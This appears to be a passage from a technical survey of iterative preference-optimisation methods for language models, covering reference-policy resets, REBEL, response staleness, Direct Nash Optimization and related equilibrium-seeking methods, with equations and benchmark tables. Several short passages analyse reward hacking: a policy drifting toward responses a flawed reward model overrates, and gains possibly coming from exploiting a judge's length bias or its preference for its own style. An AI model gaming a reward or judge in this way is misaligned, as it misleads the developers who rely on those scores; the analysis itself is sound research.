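A developer can update the responses, the reference policy and the reward model independently. New responses change where the loss is evaluated but, given enough coverage, not its optimum. A new reference policy moves the optimum because it resets every implicit margin to zero. A new reward model changes the direction of training. Many recipes keep the same reward model, although DNO's win-rate rewards still change every round.

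### Adding up the rounds

Suppose that training matches every margin exactly and the reward model stays the same. By the closed-form solution, each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta r/\beta}$ and normalises. Repeating this $T$ times gives

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,T\eta\, r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$ has the same optimum. For example, take a prompt with three possible responses, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta = \eta = 1$:

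| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL from previous policy | KL from $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | | |
| Round 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Round 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Round 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 0.16 | 2.00 |

Each round penalises only the divergence from the previous policy, which never exceeds 0.3 in this example. The divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ reaches 2.0, far more than the sum of the three steps, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Measured against $\pi_0$, the implicit margins after three rounds are $3b$, or 0.6 for the close pair and 9 for the lopsided one. If NVIDIA kept $\beta$ constant over its three RPO rounds, those rounds were in theory equivalent to one round at a third of that $\beta$.

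The same fact shows how quickly the reward grows. $\pi_T$ maximises the expected reward minus $\frac{\beta}{\eta T}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. A policy that always writes the best response $y^*$ has a divergence of $\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*)}$ from $\pi_0$, and $\pi_T$ does at least as well as it on this objective, so

$$r(y^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_T}[r] \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{\eta T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*)}.$$

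In the example, the bound is $3.0/T$, and the actual shortfalls are 1.19, 0.62 and 0.25. The bound grows only logarithmically as the best response becomes rarer.

If the reward changes between rounds, the exponent contains the sum of the rewards. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) derives this for models that take images and text and are trained on successively harder pairs. Errors peculiar to one round's reward model therefore partly average out, while errors shared by all the reward models accumulate.

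These methods use DPO-style losses, so resetting the reference policy also returns each pair's training weight, $\sigma(-a)$, to one half. Li, Yan and colleagues see this as an advantage, because under a fixed reference policy the gradient nearly vanishes on pairs that the policy already separates widely. It is a drawback when the two responses are almost equally good, because training resumes at its initial strength and widens a gap that may already be too wide.

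### More than a smaller β

If training were exact, a developer could replace the rounds with a single round at a smaller $\beta$. In practice, the loss is computed only on sampled responses. With two samples per prompt, the top-scoring response in the example appears for about 10% of prompts when sampling from $\pi_0$, 38% when sampling from the round 1 policy, and 77% when sampling from the round 2 policy. Later rounds therefore train on the responses that the policy has come to favour, whereas a single round with a small $\beta$ has to extrapolate to them from a few cases.

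Each reset also leaves the developer with a complete model to test. They can stop there, choose another $\beta$, or collect human judgments of the new responses and retrain the reward model on those judgments.

Each round weakens the anchor to the first model. Suppose the reward model is wrong about the top-scoring response, which is really worth 0. The true average reward is then the probability of the middle response, which starts at 0.25 and goes to 0.39, 0.35 and 0.19 over three rounds. It peaks after one round and ends below where it began, while the average score from the reward model climbs from 0.35 to 1.75. A single round at $\beta = 1/3$ would do the same damage, but the developer would have chosen the weak penalty knowingly. Over three rounds, $\beta$ stays at 1 and no single step looks large.

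### REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turned this loop into a general reinforcement learning algorithm. They wanted something simpler than PPO, which trains a second large network to estimate expected rewards and clips updates that change a probability too much. REBEL repeats the following:

1. For each prompt, draw a response $y$ from the current policy $\pi_t$ and a response $y'$ from a base distribution $\mu$, which is either a fixed dataset or $\pi_t$ itself.
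2. Find the policy $\pi$ that minimises the sum over all pairs of
$$\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\Big] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2.$$
3. Use the result as $\pi_{t+1}$.

Gao and colleagues use squared margin matching with $\eta = 1$ and a reset in every round. They treat $1/\beta$ as a learning rate because it determines how far each round moves the policy. A round can range from a batch of 32 prompts to the whole dataset.

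If the regression is exact, REBEL is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that takes each step by maximising a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. In REBEL, the objective is the expected reward, which is already linear in the probabilities, and the penalty is the KL divergence. Mirror descent guarantees that the expected reward never falls from one round to the next and that the shortfall shrinks like $1/T$, as in the bound above.

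REBEL also generalises the natural policy gradient, an older algorithm that measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's outputs instead of its parameters. Gao and colleagues show that replacing the log-ratios with their linear approximation and solving the regression in one step gives exactly that algorithm. The usual form of the natural policy gradient requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is infeasible for a language model. REBEL avoids the inversion by using ordinary gradient descent on the regression.

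No real regression is exact, so their main theorem assumes only that the mean squared error on pairs like the training pairs is at most $\varepsilon$ in every round. Let $\pi^\star$ be any policy to compare with, and let $C$ be the largest value of $\pi^\star(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. With a suitable $\beta$, at least one policy $\hat\pi$ among the $T$ that training produces satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\le\; O\Big(\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\varepsilon}\Big).$$

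If $\mu$ is the original policy in the example and $\pi^\star$ always writes the top-scoring response, $C$ is 20. More rounds shrink only the first term, so they can't remove the part due to regression error. The theorem guarantees that some policy in the sequence scores well under the reward model, though not necessarily the last one.

In the main experiment, REBEL trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, each with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. The win rates in per cent were:

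| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | not run |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

The standard deviations over three seeds are between 1.3 and 2.0 points, and the 6.9B figure for PPO comes from another group's work. Iterative DPO is the most useful comparison because it runs the same loop but uses the reward scores only to decide which response won. Using the size of the difference as well added 7 to 8 points. Some of this gain may come from stronger optimisation, since REBEL's policies ended slightly further from the fine-tuned model (a KL divergence of 32.6 against 29.7 at 1.4B). The gain is still better evidence for using margins than the offline tests of Sun and colleagues, in which the squared loss trailed DPO.

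A second comparison trained REBEL and DPO on the same data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. After one pass, REBEL had a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% on AlpacaEval and DPO had 44.9%. On Arena-Hard they were about level, at 34.5 and 34.0, and two further rounds of REBEL brought little improvement. Gao and colleagues also applied REBEL to an image generator, where it improved faster than PPO at first and ended at about the same score.

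*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) adapts REBEL for cases where future users' preferences differ from those in the training data. The method minimises the worst regression loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the observed one. If the KL divergence measures that distance, this amounts to giving more weight to pairs with a high loss. The Wasserstein version, which measures distance by how far the data would have to move, penalises the loss gradient instead. A chi-squared version needs a one-dimensional search at each step.

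When rewards and log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, the squared parameter error provably shrinks like $d/n$ with $n$ examples, as fast as without the protection. The protected versions beat earlier robust methods on unseen mixtures of preferences, including in tests with several reward objectives and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They guard against a change in the users but offer no specific protection against the policy drifting to responses that the reward model overrates.

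### How fresh the responses must be

REBEL's small batches mean that its responses come from a nearly current model, but sampling takes a lot of compute, so it matters how outdated the responses can be. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained 770-million-parameter models with the IPO loss on four preference datasets, changing only the source of the responses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, both to label the data and to evaluate the results. The online runs could use only a smaller preference model trained on those labels.

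In both settings, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the fine-tuned model. At equal KL divergence, online training was generally better, and its peak quality was higher on all four datasets. Both settings used the same preference labels, so extra labels can't explain the difference.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. The gap remained on three datasets and nearly closed only on the one from Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did no harm. High-quality pairs written entirely by a strong, fully trained policy did not help either. Offline training improved when the responses resembled those of the starting policy. The match between the responses and the policy at the time of training therefore seems to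 matter more than variety or quality.

Sun and colleagues found that offline DPO far outperformed online training with a learnt reward model. This may be partly because their offline responses came from the starting policy itself, which made the baseline strong. Tang and colleagues observed that their smaller preference model became less accurate as the policy drifted, which is the main argument for retraining the reward model between rounds.

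Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how stale the weights of the response-generating model became. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and, after every $s$ training steps, copied the new weights to the model that generates responses. Offline training never copies the weights, and fully online training copies them at every step. Training with values of $s$ in between is called semi-online.

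| Copying interval | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| 100 steps | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| 5 steps | not run | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| 1 step (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 |

The standard errors are 1 to 1.6 points on the first two measures. Semi-online training gave nearly all of the benefit. For the maths problems, an interval of 100 steps (6,400 prompts) was enough. The instruction-following runs used only 1,000 prompts, so one full pass took 32 steps, and an interval of 10 steps provided new responses about three times per pass. A conventional round would have been longer than any interval that worked in those runs.

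The instruction-following runs kept the reference policy fixed, so the rise from 53.2% to 81.6% came from fresh responses alone. The runs also used no reward margins, since the reward model only selected the best and worst responses. However, the reward model scored long answers higher, and responses grew longer during training, so some of the gain may come from exploiting this bias in ways that length control did not remove.

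In maths training, by contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues' successful online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference policy together with the generating model. When they kept the reference fixed in online training, response lengths collapsed and the validation reward fell. The maths runs also used a $\beta$ ten times as large (0.1 against 0.01), so a fixed reference constrained the policy more strongly.

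More recent work on reasoning tolerates much staler data. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use a close relative of REBEL called OAPL. It gives every response its own target instead of matching differences. For $G$ responses sampled from $\pi_t$, the loss on each is

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_i \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y_i) - \hat V(x)\big]\Big)^2, \qquad \hat V(x) = \beta\log\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G e^{\,r(x,y_j)/\beta}.$$

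The term $\hat V(x)$ estimates $\beta\log Z(x)$, the constant that cancels in pairwise losses. This estimate is possible because the samples come from the reference policy. The estimate also sets a target for the absolute probability of each sampled response, which a loss on differences does not do.

On competition maths, Ritter and colleagues reset the reference every 50 steps and beat a version of GRPO trained on responses at most one step old. Training also stayed stable with resets every 100 steps. On coding, they used two rounds, the first about 400 steps long, and matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a GRPO variant, using about 200,000 sampled responses instead of 650,000. However, they reported the best of four checkpoints on the test benchmark itself, which slightly inflates the coding result. None of these runs ties the policy to the original model. This is less risky here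 than in chat training because the reward comes from checking the answer, not from a reward model that the policy can exploit.

*KARL* (2026) applies the same loss to agents that search document collections. Each round generates a large new dataset, trains on it and replaces the reference policy, for at most three rounds. The developers can reuse one dataset for several training runs with different settings, so they do not need to sample new responses for each run. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such losses work on old responses even without reweighting them. The target policy is more cautious than one might expect, though it is sensitive to how the developer normalises the rewards.

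The number of training steps is probably a poor measure of how stale the responses are, since staleness should depend on how far the policy has moved since generating them. How far it moves in a given number of steps depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the task, so an interval that works for coding may not work for chat.

### Limiting reference drift

The simplest way to keep the anchor is to use $\pi_0$ as the reference policy in every round. If the reward model also stays the same, every round has the same optimum, and new responses only help the policy get closer to it. Gao and colleagues object that a policy tied to $\pi_0$ can oscillate around it without steadily improving, which makes convergence hard to prove. This is a fair concern when the fit is poor or the reward depends on the current policy, but nothing causes the policy to oscillate when the reward is fixed and the fit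 is accurate.

Between the two extremes, the next reference policy can mix the log-probabilities of $\pi_0$, with weight $\alpha$, and of $\pi_t$, with weight $1-\alpha$. Let $m_t$ be the implicit margin relative to $\pi_0$ after $t$ exact rounds, as a multiple of $b$. Each round adds one $b$ to the margin that the reference policy already has, so

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,m_t + 1,$$

which approaches $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ it stays at 1, and with $\alpha = 0$ it grows by 1 every round. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ it never exceeds 2, so no number of rounds weakens the penalty below that of a single round at $\beta/2$.

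*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) builds the reference policy by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far. If averaging parameters worked like averaging log-probabilities, equal weights would give a total margin of $(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T)b$, which is $1.83b$ after three rounds instead of $3b$. The main version learns the weights from preference data, with a bonus for spreading them across the models. It trains with DPO, which has no finite target, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

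They ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and flipped 10% of the preference labels. A small GPT-4.1 model judged the responses against those of the fine-tuned starting model. The win rates in per cent were:

| Reference policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Equal average of past policies | 56.8 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Learnt average of past policies | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |

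Fu and Xue attribute the drop in the first row to label errors that pass from one reference policy to the next. Noise can't fully explain the benefit of merging, because with no flipped labels the learnt average still led by 70.8% to 63.9% after three rounds. With half the labels flipped, the labels carry no information, and neither method improved on its first round by more than a point. The rDPO method, which corrects the loss for the rate of wrong labels and leaves the reference policy unchanged, reached 65.9% with 10% noise, so much of the gain was available without merging models.

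## Direct Nash Optimization

With a fixed reward model, extra rounds push the policy further towards the same high-scoring responses. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) instead lets the reward change with the policy from round to round, because one fixed score per response can't represent every pattern of preferences.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose 100 people rank three responses to a prompt. Thirty-five rank them A > B > C, 20 rank them B > C > A, and 45 rank them C > A > B. Each person is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle that no set of scores can match, since 80% prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A.

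A Bradley–Terry reward model still assigns scores when preferences are cyclic. If it trains on equally many comparisons of each pair, it ranks the responses by total wins, with A first, C second and B last. A policy trained on these scores with a weak KL penalty then produces A almost every time, although 65% of people prefer C to A. IPO can handle cycles, but it measures win rates against a fixed policy. If that policy produces all three responses equally often, A has the highest expected win rate, at 55%, so IPO also favours A.

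A pairwise preference model avoids this restriction by taking in both responses and predicting which one wins. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, cite tests in which a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model performed about as well as reward models based on a 13-billion-parameter Llama. This suggests that comparing two responses is easier than scoring each one, but it doesn't show that cycles are common.

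### The preference game

One can treat the choice of policy as a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a preference function gives the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that the first response wins. The first player's payoff is the expected win rate

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big],$$

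and the second player's payoff is 1 minus this.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Because the game is symmetric, there is an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy $\pi^*$, and $P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac12$ for every policy $\pi$. In the example, $\pi^*$ writes A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. Each of the three responses wins half of its comparisons with this mixture, so no opponent can win more than half the time. The equilibrium policy writes A least often, although A would have the highest score. If one response beat each of the others more than half the time, the equilibrium policy would always write that response.

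The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the win rate of the policy's strongest opponent against it, minus the policy's own win rate against that opponent. For example, a policy that always writes A loses to its strongest opponent 65% of the time, so its gap is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

### From the game to a loss

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, define the reward of a response in round $t$ as its expected win rate against the current policy's own responses:

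$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

Each round looks for the policy that maximises $P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$. The first term is the average of $r_t$ over responses from $\pi$, so this is the standard objective with $r_t$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference policy. Its solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_t(x,y)/\beta}.$$

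The implicit margin between two responses should therefore equal the difference in their win rates, $b = r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2)$. DNO trains the model towards this target with the target-first KL loss, measuring $a$ relative to $\pi_t$. The responses can come from any policy, including a stronger model.

If training solves the objective exactly, each policy beats the previous one. Staying at $\pi_t$ gives the objective a value of $\tfrac12$, and the maximum can't be lower, so

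$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

When preferences are cyclic, however, beating the previous policy is not the same as approaching the equilibrium. In the example, exact rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ give:

| Policy | A | B | C | Strongest reply | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | A | 0.55 |
| Round 1 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.40 | C | 0.56 |
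| Round 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | B | 0.54 |
| Round 15 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | A | 0.69 |
| Equilibrium | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | any | 0.50 |

The most common response changes from A to C to B. Every policy beats its predecessor, but the starting policy would win 55% of comparisons against the round 15 policy.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average policy, which answers each prompt with a policy picked at random from all the rounds. This guarantee comes from online learning theory and requires $\beta$ to grow with the square root of the number of rounds $T$. For the same exact update, Zhang and colleagues show that the average policy's duality gap is at most $4\sqrt{D/T}$, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one.

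This worst-case bound shrinks slowly. With three equally likely responses, $D = \log 3 \approx 1.1$. After three rounds the bound is 2.4, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1, and it takes about 1,760 rounds to reach 0.1. A language model has far more possible responses, so its $D$ is much larger.

Real training also doesn't solve each round exactly. Rosset and colleagues bound the error of a single round under these assumptions:

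- The network can represent the exact update of every policy that training might reach (realisability).
- The log-ratio of any response's probabilities under two successive policies stays between $-R$ and $R$.
- The training pairs cover the responses that the old and new policies favour, as measured by a coefficient $C_t$.

With $N$ pairs, the expected squared total variation distance between the trained policy and the exact update is then at most proportional to $C_t R^2/N$, times a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Rosset and colleagues expect these errors to add to the duality gap of the average policy but do not prove it.

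### The practical version

Computing $r_t$ exactly would require comparing each response with everything the policy might write. The practical algorithm replaces this step with ratings. Each round works as follows:

1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy, and add one from a stronger model, the teacher.
2. Ask a language model to rate all six side by side on a six-point scale.
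3. Form pairs in which the chosen response has a rating of at least 5 and leads the rejected one by at least 2 points. A lead of 1 point is enough if the policy itself wrote the chosen response.
4. Add old pairs without rating them again, up to 30% of the previous round's pairs, 15% of those from the round before, and so on.
5. Train for at most one pass with the ordinary DPO loss, using $\pi_t$ as the reference policy.

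The output is the policy that scores best on validation data, since randomly alternating between all the policies would be impractical.

The ratings also lose much of what made DNO suitable for cyclic preferences. In any one round, $r_t$ also gives each response a single number, but it accounts for cycles because that number changes when the opponent changes. A rubric based on correctness and concision is a mostly fixed standard, although rating the responses side by side may make the scores partly relative.

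### Why the gap filter is needed

The DPO loss is the KL matching loss with a target probability of 1. Direct Nash Optimization uses a lower target. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference $b$ is at most 1, and the target probability is at most $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, even when one response always wins and the other always loses.

Rosset and colleagues get around this by raising $\eta$ and $\beta$ together, which keeps the same optimal policy but moves the target probabilities towards 1:

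| Difference in win rates | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 5$ | $\eta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With a large enough $\eta$, DPO approximates the DNO loss except on close pairs. Raising $\eta$ further would extend the approximation to those pairs, but would also increase the amount of data the theory requires. The algorithm therefore drops close pairs so that a moderate $\eta$ is enough.

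The practical version thus uses margins only to select pairs, so a 2-point margin and a 5-point margin get the same infinite target. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, add that a large gap on a rating scale does not necessarily mean a large gap in win rates. The scaling argument also depends on a fairly large $\beta$, but both groups used values of 0.1 or less. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 10$, a win-rate difference of 0.5 requires a log-probability shift of 50, so the policy is only weakly tied to its reference.

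### The original results

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and split the UltraFeedback prompts into three sets, one per round. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the teacher responses and rated the candidates. It was also the opponent and the judge on AlpacaEval. The win rates in per cent were:

| Training | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8 | 7.0 |
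| Supervised training on the chosen responses | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Offline DPO, four passes | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| Teacher always counts as the winner | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| Practical DNO, three rounds | 22.6 | 25.0 |

DNO's lead over offline DPO shrinks from 6.8 points to 3.1 after the length correction. Average response length in the training samples rose from 162 words to 671 after the first round, then fell to 361 after the second. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems dropped from 63.5% to 54.2% over the three rounds, although the average over six academic tests rose slightly.

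In an offline DPO run, training on only the 42,000 pairs with a large gap gave a raw win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for all 63,000. When Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three rounds and trained the starting model on them in one shuffled pass, the length-controlled win rate was 18.6% instead of 22.6%. The lower rate agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that responses help most when they match the policy at the time of training.

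The best-known result, a length-controlled win rate of 33%, comes from a larger run with six rounds and about ten times as many prompts. Each of those rounds cost about $6,000 for sampling and $34,000 for ratings.

### An independent re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues, at the software company Synopsys, rebuilt the practical algorithm from its published description. They ran it in 2024 and published the results in November 2026. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 on UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, served as teacher, rater, judge and main opponent. The length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, and the average response lengths in characters, were:

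| | Llama 8B: win rate (%) | Length | Mistral 7B: win rate (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 2,237 | 6.8 | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 39.0 | 3,281 | 9.9 | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 41.6 | 3,626 | 13.6 | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 45.3 | 3,786 | 18.4 | 7,506 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0 | 2,173 | 7.1 | 1,465 |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4 | 1,873 | 23.1 | 1,464 |

The raw win rates rose by similar amounts, from 35.5% to 48.3% for Llama and from 5.5% to 18.5% for Mistral. Their standard errors are at most 1.9 points, so the gains are clear under this judge. But Mistral's responses became more than five times as long. About 5% of Llama's responses reached or nearly reached the generation limit, and some of these were cut off.

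Against an older opponent, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 49.6% to 70.2%. However, offline DPO reached 66.4%, more than DNO achieved in either of its first two rounds. Mistral peaked at 38.7% in the second round and ended at 38.2%.

The ratings do not have to come from a proprietary model. With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, the smaller Llama reached 40.1% against GPT-4o, 62% of the original gain. With Mistral Large, Mistral 7B reached 16.3%, or 82% of the gain. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in those runs, so they limit this conclusion to the rating step.

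In the first round, GPT-4o rated Llama's responses 1.58 points lower on average than its own. By the third, it rated them 0.26 points higher. Part of this change came from GPT-4o's average rating of its own responses falling from 4.86 to 4.26, although those responses were written in advance. Later prompts may have been harder, or GPT-4o may have rated each response relative to the responses it was compared with. On AlpacaEval, the final Llama model was about level with GPT-4o, winning 388 comparisons and losing 416.

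### Which components matter

The ablations used Llama in a separate configuration, in which the full method scored 43.9%:

| Variant | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher response | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Teacher always counts as the winner | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
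| No old pairs | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

All four changes seem to lower scores substantially, but mainly in the length-controlled column, as three of the raw rates are within a point of the full method's. The length correction is meant to offset the judge's preference for long answers, yet it raises the score of the run with the longest answers and lowers the others. Length alone doesn't explain this, because a run of the full method with three samples per prompt scored 46.0% with answers averaging only 2,700 characters.

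The run without old pairs also started from a different, fine-tuned checkpoint. Another run from that checkpoint reused old pairs, and its length-controlled rate was 9.9 points higher and its raw rate 3.5 points higher. This is the best evidence for reusing old pairs, though the raw difference could be due to chance.

The number of responses sampled from the policy per prompt made little difference. With one, three, five or seven, the length-controlled win rates were between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. In theory, more samples give a better estimate of $r_t$, each response's win rate against the policy. But a single sample did just as well, which suggests that the practical algorithm's gains don't come from estimating $r_t$.

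The size of the required rating gap also had little effect:

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1 |

All the results are within 2.4 points of each other, but a gap of 1 should have done noticeably worse if the filter mattered mainly because it makes DPO a better approximation. The threshold also changes the number of pairs and how many of them the teacher wins, so these effects may partly cancel. Tsai and colleagues did not test training without a filter. These runs used different scripts with a limit on training steps, which may be why even the standard gap of 2 scored 6 points below the full method in the other ablations.

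Every figure comes from a single training run. The two learning rates tried gave win rates against the older GPT-4 that differed by 5 to 10 points, about as much as most of the ablations changed the score against GPT-4o. GPT-4o's several roles are a bigger problem, because its response was the chosen one in between 23% and 67% of each round's new pairs. A policy could therefore score better by sounding more like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite later research in which judges clearly favoured models trained on the judge's own output. They included no judge from another developer, no human ratings and no tests of reasoning, knowledge or cyclic preferences. All the models are now well out of date.

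### Other methods that seek the equilibrium

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use the same update as DNO but give each response its own target. Their method, SPPO, minimises

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \big[\hat r_t(x,y) - \tfrac12\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the win rate estimated from a few samples. The constant $\tfrac12$ stands in for $\beta\log Z(x)$. This is a good approximation when $\beta$ is large, because a policy's average win rate against itself is exactly one half. Unlike a loss on differences, this one pushes winning responses up and losing ones down in absolute terms. With a small preference model and no GPT-4 data, SPPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% on AlpacaEval. Its weak point is the estimate, since Zhang and colleagues calculate that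 pinning down one response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 comparisons. *S-SPPO* (2026) rescales SPPO's margins by how similar the two responses are in meaning.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the estimate. It applies IPO's argument to random draws from the current policy, so it needs only one label per pair and keeps IPO's target of $\tfrac12$. The reference policy mixes $\pi_t$ with the original model, which corresponds to a game with a KL penalty for both players. In that game, the last policy converges to the equilibrium, and the KL divergence between them shrinks like $1/T$, so there is no need to average the policies.

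In the INPO experiments, however, each pair consisted of the best and worst of eight responses, which violates the condition that pairs be drawn at random. The gains also don't depend entirely on general preferences. With a pairwise preference model, INPO reached 42.6% on AlpacaEval and iterative DPO reached 28.5%. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, which can't express cyclic preferences, the figures were 37.6% and 28.3%, so about two-thirds of INPO's lead remained.

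The 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, ONPO, uses optimistic mirror descent. It assumes that the next round's win rates will resemble the last round's and takes an extra step in that direction. This improves the bound on the average policy's duality gap to $4\sqrt{D}/T$, which in the three-response example reaches 0.1 after 42 rounds instead of 1,760. All the methods in their comparison used the same preference model, and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval in per cent were:

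| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| SPPO | 33.1 | 38.5 |
| INPO | 35.3 | 44.2 |
| ONPO | 42.8 | 48.6 |

ONPO scored highest on Arena-Hard with Mistral, but with Llama it scored slightly below INPO. The experiments used the last policy, which the improved bound doesn't cover. The extra step makes the last round's win rates count twice in the final policy, so some of the gain may come from moving further from the starting model.

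All these methods explore only by sampling from the policy as it changes. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that the total shortfall from exploring this way can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. Their alternative adds a supervised term to the loss and uses a second, adversarial policy to find responses the main policy would rarely try.

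## Whether further rounds keep improving the model

NVIDIA scored Nemotron-4 340B after the DPO stage and after each of the three RPO rounds in 2024. Most of the improvement came in the first round:

| Benchmark | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (%) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (%) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
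| HumanEval (%) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

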